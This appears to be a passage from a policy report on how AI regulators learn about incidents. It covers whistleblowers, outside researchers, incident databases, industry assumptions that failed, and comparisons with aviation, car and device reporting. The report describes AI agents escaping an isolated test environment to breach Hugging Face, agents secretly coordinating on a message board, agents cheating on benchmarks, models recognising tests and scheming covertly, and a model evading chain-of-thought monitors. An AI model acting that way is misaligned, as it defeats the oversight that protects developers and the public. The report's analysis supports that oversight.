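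Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the escape that led to the Hugging Face breach and warned the government. Grassley's bill would probably have protected that employee. SB 53 might not have, because the escape did not obviously threaten 50 lives. The employee would have had a stronger claim to protection if OpenAI had been breaking a promise of secure isolation in its framework, since any employee may report a violation.

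### What an insider can supply

William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers at the company could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Under SB 53, a company would not have to report such a weakness as an incident unless someone exploited it and the consequences were severe enough. A safety framework could also list the access controls accurately without revealing how easily staff could get past them.

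Insiders can also explain why a company took a risk. In late September 2026, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had warned that nobody was supervising model tests closely enough. Executives dismissed the warnings because they did not want to delay releases, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An incident report to Cal OES need not mention such warnings. A regulator might fund research into a problem that nobody had foreseen, but if executives had known about it and gone ahead, the regulator would have more reason to look at who can delay a release.

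Some disclosures are harder for a regulator to check. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His warning drew wide attention, but it was mainly a judgement about where the companies were heading. A regulator could check Saunders's claim by asking for the access logs, but it would have to ask Coxon what he had seen.

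Employees may have to risk money to remain free to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Saunders told senators that departing staff who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and that those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. A regulator could therefore have mistaken the silence of those who signed for a lack of concern.

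In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. SB 53 has since banned contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but the San Francisco Public Press notes that the law does not mention the loss of equity. A court might treat cancelled shares as retaliation, but an employee would have to risk losing them to find out. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, and Kokotajlo stood to lose 200 times that amount. A successful lawsuit could cost the company more than the penalty.

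### How outsiders find what a developer missed

The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki did not need the company's permission, because the agents had left their messages on a public site. Wikis usually keep the time, account name and text of every edit. A researcher can put the edits in order, look for repeated phrases and see whether one account used an answer that another had posted. This can show that agents were cooperating even if each looked harmless on its own.

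Public traces don't show what the agents' instructions were, or whether the developer's monitoring had raised an alarm. They can also mislead, since anyone can write on a wiki and claim to be an OpenAI agent. A regulator would need to compare the edits with the developer's logs to confirm who was responsible.

Outsiders can also show that an incident reached further than first thought. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Reuters reported the agent in the Hugging Face case had also compromised a customer of Modal, another technology company.

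### Legal risk and safe harbours

Reading a public website is usually safe. Testing a model is riskier, because a researcher who tries to get past its safeguards may break the developer's terms of service. The developer could close the researcher's account or sue. A researcher who accesses a computer system without permission could also face prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under that law for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it less clearly covers research on other problems, such as whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

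A safe harbour would protect researchers who follow agreed rules. They might have to use their own accounts, avoid other people's data, stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, and tell the developer before publishing. In return, the developer would promise not to sue them or close their accounts. The second promise matters too, because a researcher without an account cannot check whether the developer has fixed the flaw.

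A flaw-disclosure programme gives outside researchers somewhere to report the flaws they find. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a model reveal dangerous instructions in 30 of 100 attempts. The report would give the model version, the prompt, the success rate and the steps to reproduce the result. The developer would confirm the result, fix the flaw and reply within a set period, such as 90 days, after which the researcher could publish. If the prompt also worked on three competitors' models, a central office could alert all four developers at once, which a company's private programme has no duty to do.

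Developers may worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. A safe harbour that depends on conduct rather than credentials deals with this fairly well, since anyone who steals data or sells a flaw they find would lose its protection. A legal safe harbour would be more reliable than a voluntary one, because a developer that writes its own rules could exclude embarrassing subjects or forbid publication.

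*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) backed both whistleblower protections and safe harbours for outside evaluators, but SB 53 includes only the whistleblower protections. According to LawAI, the law also does not protect evaluation companies from retaliation, even when they take part in a government investigation. A developer can therefore cut off an evaluator's access for telling the state what it saw.

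### How public databases collect incidents

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article or other public account of harm, or near harm, involving an AI system. A human editor then creates a numbered incident for it or adds it to an existing one.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software searches news articles for events involving AI and groups articles that appear to describe the same event. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly have led to harm, so the monitor can include near misses, but only if journalists write about them. Automation lets it list thousands of events, many more than the AI Incident Database. But the software can also list one event twice if newspapers describe it differently, or merge two similar events into one entry. The totals of the two collections therefore shouldn't be added or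 compared.

Both collections depend heavily on the press. A fake video of a politician is public as soon as someone posts it and is easy to report, but a job applicant whom a model wrongly rejects may never learn that AI was involved. English-language stories also spread more widely, and the OECD's monitor began by analysing articles in English. A faulty benefits system that only a local Portuguese newspaper covered would be easy to miss, while an American chatbot's strange reply might appear in dozens of articles.

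Mumtaz and colleagues judged 1,123 of the AI Incident Database's 1,365 records relevant to the governance of deployed AI, then removed about half of those because they involved deliberate misuse or pure misinformation. Such cases may make up half of all AI incidents, or scams and fake videos may be easier to notice than biased decisions or failures inside a company.

Public databases' coverage is very low where anyone has been able to estimate it. Mengesha and colleagues made a rough estimate of how often chatbots responded badly to Americans seeking support about suicide or self-harm. By that estimate, the AI Incident Database held about one entry for every 330,000 conversations with a bad response in 2025. The database may have captured a much larger share of the deaths, because most of those conversations probably did not end in an injury and the press tends to report the worst cases.

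### What a regulator must do with each source

| | Employees | Outside researchers | Public databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can warn before any harm occurs | Days to months after traces appear | After the press reports an event |
| Detail | Decisions, ignored warnings and internal documents | Behaviour, dates and tests that others can repeat | Mostly what journalists could find out |
| Reliability | First-hand, but an employee may see only part of the picture or hold a grudge | Others can often check the evidence, but the cause may be unclear | Good evidence that someone reported an event, weak evidence of how common it is |
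| Independence from the developer | Low while the employee depends on it for pay or equity | High, unless the researcher needs its money or special access | High, though many news stories start with a company announcement |

Employees offer the best chance of an early warning, but a regulator has to be able to act on what they say. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't involve breaking the law, and that Cal OES lacks clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Both need technical staff who can tell a serious warning from a mistaken one, and both need to protect the source when they investigate. If the attorney general asked for a memo that only five people had read, the company could quickly work out who had talked. Asking for every memo on the subject from the past year would be safer.

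The attorney general must also publish an anonymised summary of employees' reports each year, starting by 1 January 2027. If only one or two people report in a year, even a brief description could identify them.

Outside researchers need legal protection and an office that is required to read what they send. Cal OES has no such requirement. A regulator that receives a credible report should immediately ask the developer to preserve its logs, because the company may routinely delete old records.

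Public databases are most useful for helping regulators decide what to ask. Several similar entries about different companies could justify asking all of them for their internal counts of such incidents. The regulator would first need to remove duplicates and search for cases in other languages. It should also ask companies that have no entries, since a developer will look safer in a database if its models' failures happen out of public view.

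## Which assumptions behind industry practice proved wrong, and who found out?

Developers base their decisions about how to test, contain and monitor their models partly on beliefs that most of the industry shares. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 contradicted or weakened five of these beliefs. A sixth belief was alarming, but an experiment gave reason for less concern.

### Serious risk begins at public release

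OpenAI came close to stating the assumption that a model poses risks mainly after it is deployed in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needed adequate safeguards before deployment, while only a model at the next level, "Critical", also needed them during development. This made some sense, because customers can't misuse a model that hasn't been released. METR had already disputed the idea in January 2025, arguing that thieves could steal an unreleased model, staff could misuse it, or it could cause harm on its own.

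A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's customers used its models with standing instructions, software that reviews an agent's actions, and filters for dangerous requests, but the models in the July tests ran without these protections. OpenAI also used AI to monitor most of its in-house coding agents and many of its training runs, but not these tests.

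OpenAI later ran its monitors on the records and concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that its newest models, the Astra class, must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them.

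### Isolated test environments contain what is tested

Developers switch off a model's filters to measure its hacking skills because they trust the test environment to contain it. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment that failed in July. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

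Agents had begun leaving one another notes in this repository in May. On 26 May, an agent made the service send a request to the internet on its behalf. By 4 July, the agents were so active that the service crashed. The security team removed exposed passwords and had rebuilt the service by 8 July. That day, agents regained internet access and set up a new message board.

An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the breach. The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI staff therefore had the first evidence against the assumption, but the public learned of the problem only after Hugging Face detected an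 intrusion.

Anthropic's test environments failed for a different reason, a configuration error. An inspector with a checklist could find an open internet connection, but not a software flaw that nobody knows about. OpenAI's agents used several such flaws, so a regulator should assume that any single barrier can fail. Established risk management already does this, and Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal.

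OpenAI has since adopted a similar principle for its networks, adding controls so that agents cannot reach the internet by compromising a single machine or service. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should also pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Developers publish the results of behavioural tests in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. The results are a good guide only if the model behaves the same way outside tests, and models can often distinguish tests from real use.

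Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed that models can often tell tests from real use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people.

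In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, reported signs of scheming, or hidden misalignment, in controlled tests of several frontier models. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model to behave better, its rate of covert actions in the tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use.

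Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it identifies 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). If the next version identifies 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to about 1.5%. The developer could report that it had almost halved misbehaviour, although customers would see no change.

A model can also behave worse in tests than in the product built on it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure while attempting the same kind of hacking tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Testing the bare model would therefore greatly overstate this danger to customers, but the danger inside the company would be higher than a test of the product suggested.

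The agents' beliefs about the test also affected what they did. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. But some had read the test's public paper and code and believed that the scoring program would also check how they found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

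Developers can look for problems in real conversations. OpenAI used AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and found that these were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. This method could help find problems that no one thought to test for. It would be less useful for finding harm to other people, such as an agent breaking into a stranger's server to help its user, because the user might be pleased with the result.

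### A model's written reasoning remains a dependable thing to monitor

Many frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use other AI models to check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. This worked well on the records of the Hugging Face breach, where the agents had written openly that their actions were probably unauthorised.

OpenAI researchers, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recounts. OpenAI nevertheless came to rely on it more heavily. On 26 August 2026, the company announced that it would require such monitoring for all training and tests in which its most capable models use tools.

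Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought was less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" from previous models. Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, scoring 60.9% compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

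OpenAI also said that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 in-house coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, but a model that reveals less in its reasoning could also get fewer flags without behaving better. This is less likely to explain the whole drop, because OpenAI's monitors read a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

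Part of the concern is that Astra is a looped transformer. It can pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work internally before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

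Astra showed that a regulator can't assume monitoring written reasoning will work as well on the next model as it did on the last, though it did not show that the method is useless. OpenAI similarly concluded that developers need ways to check alignment that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning. It also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

### Leading benchmarks measure what they claim

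Developers use benchmarks, standard sets of test problems, to compare models and track dangerous abilities. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known programming benchmarks, is a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. OpenAI said tracking this kind of ability was an important part of its Preparedness Framework.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in about 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some tests required a specific function name that was not in the instructions, so a correct solution could fail.

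A model that solved every problem except those 82 would have scored about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and some of this apparent slowdown in AI progress may have come from models approaching the highest score they could legitimately get.

Some of the scores were also unreliable. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions, which suggests that this material was in their training data. The three models came from different companies, so comparing the companies' scores would not have revealed the problem.

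OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI later audited that benchmark too. Software first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of those broken, while engineers who reviewed them separately judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

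The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark, or about 587 tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, only about 512 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 75 broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some tests were too lenient, and a model could also have guessed an unstated requirement. Copying is another possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

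A regulator that required developers to report SWE-Bench Pro scores, as Charnock and colleagues proposed, would have got precise numbers that were hard to interpret. Flawed tests can make a model's score too low, and copied answers can make it too high. Regulators should therefore require developers to report, along with a benchmark score, what they did to check the benchmark.

### An alarming assumption that an experiment weakened

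By early 2025, AI models outscored most biology experts on some written tests. METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Such results raised the fear that a model could help a beginner do dangerous laboratory work, and partly because of them, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced stronger biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution.

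Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the fear directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either frontier models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on harmless versions of tasks involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

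| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but participants with AI models tended to get further through the steps of each task. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made beginners somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

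The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than for no effect. Only nine people completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it.

AI still appears to help beginners much more with work on a screen than in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. A regulator that had only this study could easily have overestimated how much the models would help in a laboratory.

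The trial is much weaker evidence about current models. Participants used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available partway through. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was one reason the beginners failed, newer models might help beginners more. But better advice doesn't guarantee better laboratory work, and only another laboratory trial could show how much difference it makes.

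### Whether regulators learned before the public

| Assumption | Who first had contrary evidence | When the public learned | Did a regulator know earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risk begins at release | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | July 2026 | The Commission probably learned of OpenAI's role shortly before the public |
| Test environments contain models | OpenAI staff, in late May 2026 | July 2026 | As above; no regulator is known to have heard in May |
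| Tests predict use | Researchers and developers | 2025, when they published | None is known to have |
| Written reasoning stays dependable | OpenAI, in tests of Astra | September 2026 | Unclear |
| Benchmarks measure what they claim | OpenAI and Artificial Analysis | 2026, when OpenAI published its audits | None is known to have |
| AI greatly helps beginners in the laboratory | The trial's researchers | February 2026 | Unclear |

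Regulators often had to ask for details after a problem became public. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more information about the Hugging Face breach, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. Two months after OpenAI's statement on Astra, the Commission asked about models becoming harder to monitor.

A regulator loses little by learning about a benchmark audit at the same time as the public, but it loses more when it learns about a containment failure that way. If OpenAI had told a regulator in late May that agents were reaching the internet from isolated machines, the regulator could have asked other developers to check their test environments. Anthropic might then have found its configuration error two months sooner.

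### Why an incident count seldom exposes a shared assumption

Suppose five developers all isolate their dangerous tests the same way and report four escapes in a year. The regulator can't tell from that whether isolation stopped 96 of 100 attempts or four of eight. It also can't tell whether another method would have worked better, because no developer used one and so there is no comparison group.

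Comparing the five developers doesn't solve this, because the regulator might pressure a company that had two escapes to become more like a company that had none, even though both relied on the same weak method.

A single incident can still disprove the claim that something never happens. The Hugging Face breach revealed the weakness in OpenAI's containment because investigators could trace the agents' route through the package service. A regulator told only the number of breaches would have known that containment failed once, but not which common practice to question.

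### How to test an assumption that everyone shares

Developers could record predictions before they know the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues did this for the biology trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asking 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records. The median prediction was that 27% of the group with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists were further off despite their expertise, with a median of 40%.

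Recording the predictions made it harder to claim afterwards that the result had been obvious. It also showed how much the evidence changed people's minds. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimated risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged.

A regulator could ask developers for similar predictions about their safeguards. Suppose five developers each estimate a 1% chance that a model will escape from their test environment this year, and models then escape at three of them. If the estimates were right and the risks were independent, the chance of escapes at three or more developers would be about one in 100,000. Either the developers were far too confident or their environments shared a weakness, and the regulator would have good reason to investigate both.

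Developers that already plan to introduce a new safeguard could create the missing comparison group by starting at different times, some in January and others in April, with the order chosen by lot. Five companies are too few for a reliable comparison, so randomising thousands of test runs within each company would be better. The groups would need separate computer systems, because agents in one group could otherwise share what they had learned with the other, as OpenAI's agents did through the package service. Delaying a safeguard would be hard to justify if there were already strong evidence that it prevented serious harm.

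Deliberate tests are often faster. A developer could stage 20 harmless breaches without warning the staff who monitor its systems. If the staff noticed 12, the detection rate would be 60%. If they also found 30 real breaches that year, the true number would be about 50 (30 ÷ 0.6), assuming the real breaches were as easy to notice as the staged ones. The regulator could then estimate how many breaches the developer missed, which it cannot do from incident reports alone.

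An examiner could check benchmarks the same way, by writing new problems, keeping them private and comparing each model's score on them with its score on similar public problems. If every model did much worse on the private problems, the public scores would probably be inflated across the industry.

Trials involving people take longer. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to check models released in between. This makes sense for models that stay on a developer's servers, because the developer can strengthen their safeguards if a trial finds a problem. It is riskier for models with published weights, which a developer cannot take back.

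## What do reporting systems in aviation, cars and medicine show?

Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices also depend on others to tell them what has gone wrong. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to an agency that has no power to punish them, car companies must report crashes involving automated driving, and device manufacturers must report injuries and dangerous malfunctions. These systems have led to safety improvements, but regulators have missed dangers that companies or doctors already knew about.

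### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

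The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to hear about such near misses, but pilots had reason to fear an agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA receives the reports and removes the names, while the FAA pays for the system and offers people who file reports some protection from punishment.

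NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the limits of that protection. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule. It waives the fine or suspension only if the pilot reported the violation within ten days and the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the pilot for details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the pilot's name, as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.

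By April 2026 ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but recipients often do. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for one in use. NASA says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight.

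Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine American industries and attributed part of this success to NASA's independence. But only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined a similar system that NASA runs for railways. Confidentiality and a neutral operator were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join, and some that did later left because they thought the system was ineffective.

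Another body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates the causes of accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. Companies can take part in its investigations, which gives them early access to information about their own products.

### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development and extended it to low speeds, but the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know this. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials.

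ASRS could not make up for what Boeing withheld. Airline pilots could hardly have reported a problem with MCAS before the first crash, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. The aircraft that crashed in October had a near miss on its previous flight, caused by the same fault. The crew regained control but left important details out of their report, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

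Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an MCAS failure. In September 2019 the NTSB found that this assumption did not properly account for the many alarms that would sound at once. It recommended that the FAA have other manufacturers check their aircraft for the same assumption. An AI regulator would need this kind of investigation after a containment failure.

The FAA had known enough to act sooner. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came 132 days after the first.

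### Crash reports for automated cars

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The order covers automated systems that do all the driving and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road.

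Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) explains that, in 2023, NHTSA allowed five days for some crashes of fully automated systems, such as those in which an airbag deployed but nobody needed hospital treatment and no pedestrian or cyclist was involved. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes the 2025 amendment, which extended the five-day deadline to all serious crashes, added a damage threshold for some minor ones, and dropped the monthly report that companies had to file even if they had nothing to report.

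An AI regulator should be slow to copy that last change. Because there are only a few developers, a monthly statement from each that it had looked for incidents and found none would take little effort. It would also help the regulator distinguish a month in which a company found no incidents from one in which it failed to report.

The order's definitions are a better model. A "crash" requires a physical impact, and the deadline starts when a company receives an allegation from any source, including a news story, even if it has not verified the facts. A company therefore has less room to delay than a California developer that can argue about when it "discovered" an incident.

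NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes of cars using Level 2 driver-assistance systems over about ten months, 273 of them involving Teslas. Many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner tells them. NHTSA warns that a company with better data collection may therefore report more crashes. An AI developer that monitors its agents closely could look dangerous for the same reason.

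The reports have helped NHTSA find defects. In May 2024, partly because of crash reports, it began investigating Waymo's driverless cars, several of which had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. A year later, Waymo recalled the software in more than 1,200 vehicles.

Cruise, another driverless-car company, showed how a prompt report can mislead. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash the next day but left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine.

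A shorter deadline would not have prevented this. The regulators needed the complete video and a reason to ask for it. NHTSA declined to require independent verification of every report because it would add work and delay the first notice (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). Instead, it checks reports against police records, press coverage and complaints. This is reasonable for crashes on public roads, but outsiders don't produce such records when an AI agent misbehaves on its developer's own servers.

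### Medical-device reports

Manufacturers must generally tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days if one of their devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again, which includes some near misses. Hospitals have reporting duties too, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

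The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year. Manufacturers submit about 90% of the reports in its central database, according to an analysis cited by Wei and Heim. These figures don't measure how many problems go unreported. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office found that less than 1% of the device problems identified in hospitals reached the FDA. In 1990, Congress required hospitals to report some events, so the 1986 figure is a poor guide to reporting today.

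Serious gaps in reporting remained, however. Power morcellators cut up tissue so that surgeons can remove it through a small incision, but they can spread undetected cancer. The FDA cleared the first one in 1991 but received no report of this problem until December 2013. The devices were working as designed, so doctors may not have seen the cancer's spread as a device failure.

Reports did help to remove another dangerous product, though slowly. In 2008, the FDA warned doctors about complications from surgical mesh implanted through the vagina, after receiving more than 1,000 reports of them over three years. In 2012 it ordered manufacturers to study the mesh's safety, and in 2019 it ordered those still selling mesh for transvaginal repair of pelvic organ prolapse to stop.

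Active surveillance can be faster because investigators do not wait for someone to suspect the device. Resnic and colleagues tested this in a 2017 study, using a registry that recorded heart procedures whether or not anything went wrong. They followed about 73,000 patients whose doctors had closed the artery with a device called Mynx, and compared them with similar patients who had received alternatives. Complications occurred in 1.2% of the Mynx group and 0.8% of the others. The system raised its first alert within a year of monitoring.

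A doctor would struggle to notice four extra complications per 1,000 patients, and would have no single suspicious event to report. An AI equivalent would regularly search a sample of every developer's agent logs, using the same definition of misbehaviour. Anthropic's search of 140,000 test runs after the Hugging Face breach was a one-off exercise of this kind at one company.

### Seven design choices

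Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions. Their scale of risk starts with a hazard (a dangerous condition), followed by a situation (something is exposed to the hazard), a near miss and finally a harm event. The table applies their dimensions to the three systems.

| Dimension | Aviation (ASRS) | Automated cars | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Mainly accountability for defects | Both |
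| Who reports, and to whom | Aviation workers and others, to NASA | Named companies, to NHTSA | Manufacturers, hospitals and others, to the FDA |
| Type of incident: safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Level of risk | Hazards and near misses | Crashes | Harm and dangerous malfunctions |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory for manufacturers and hospitals |
| Anonymity | Confidential | Companies named publicly | Manufacturers named publicly |
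| Action after a report | Alerts and a public database | Investigations and recalls | Warnings, inspections and recalls |

Reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals require different designs. Pilots admit mistakes more readily to an agency that cannot fine them, but a regulator without that power has little influence over a careless company. California separates the two goals only partly. Cal OES may pass an incident report to the attorney general, who can sue, so a developer has less protection than a pilot who reports to NASA.

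In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, the AI policy research organisation GovAI made seven recommendations for frontier AI in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

| GovAI's recommendation | Dimension it mainly affects | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Level of risk | ASRS; device malfunctions |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | None directly | Test vehicles on public roads |
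| Investigate serious cases independently | Action after a report | NTSB |
| Make it easier to attribute agents' actions | Anonymity, of the agent rather than the reporter | Vehicle and device identification numbers |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Action after a report | Flight recorders |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Enforcement | The FAA's limited immunity |
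| Require plans for fixes, check them and share the lessons | Action after a report | Recalls; ASRS alerts |

In GovAI's summary, none of the seven adds a way for users or the public to report incidents. The device record suggests this is a mistake, because doctors and patients can see harm that a manufacturer cannot. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. In AI, the equivalent of a retailer is often the company that built an application on someone else's model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, partly because voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents.

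### Near misses and internal testing

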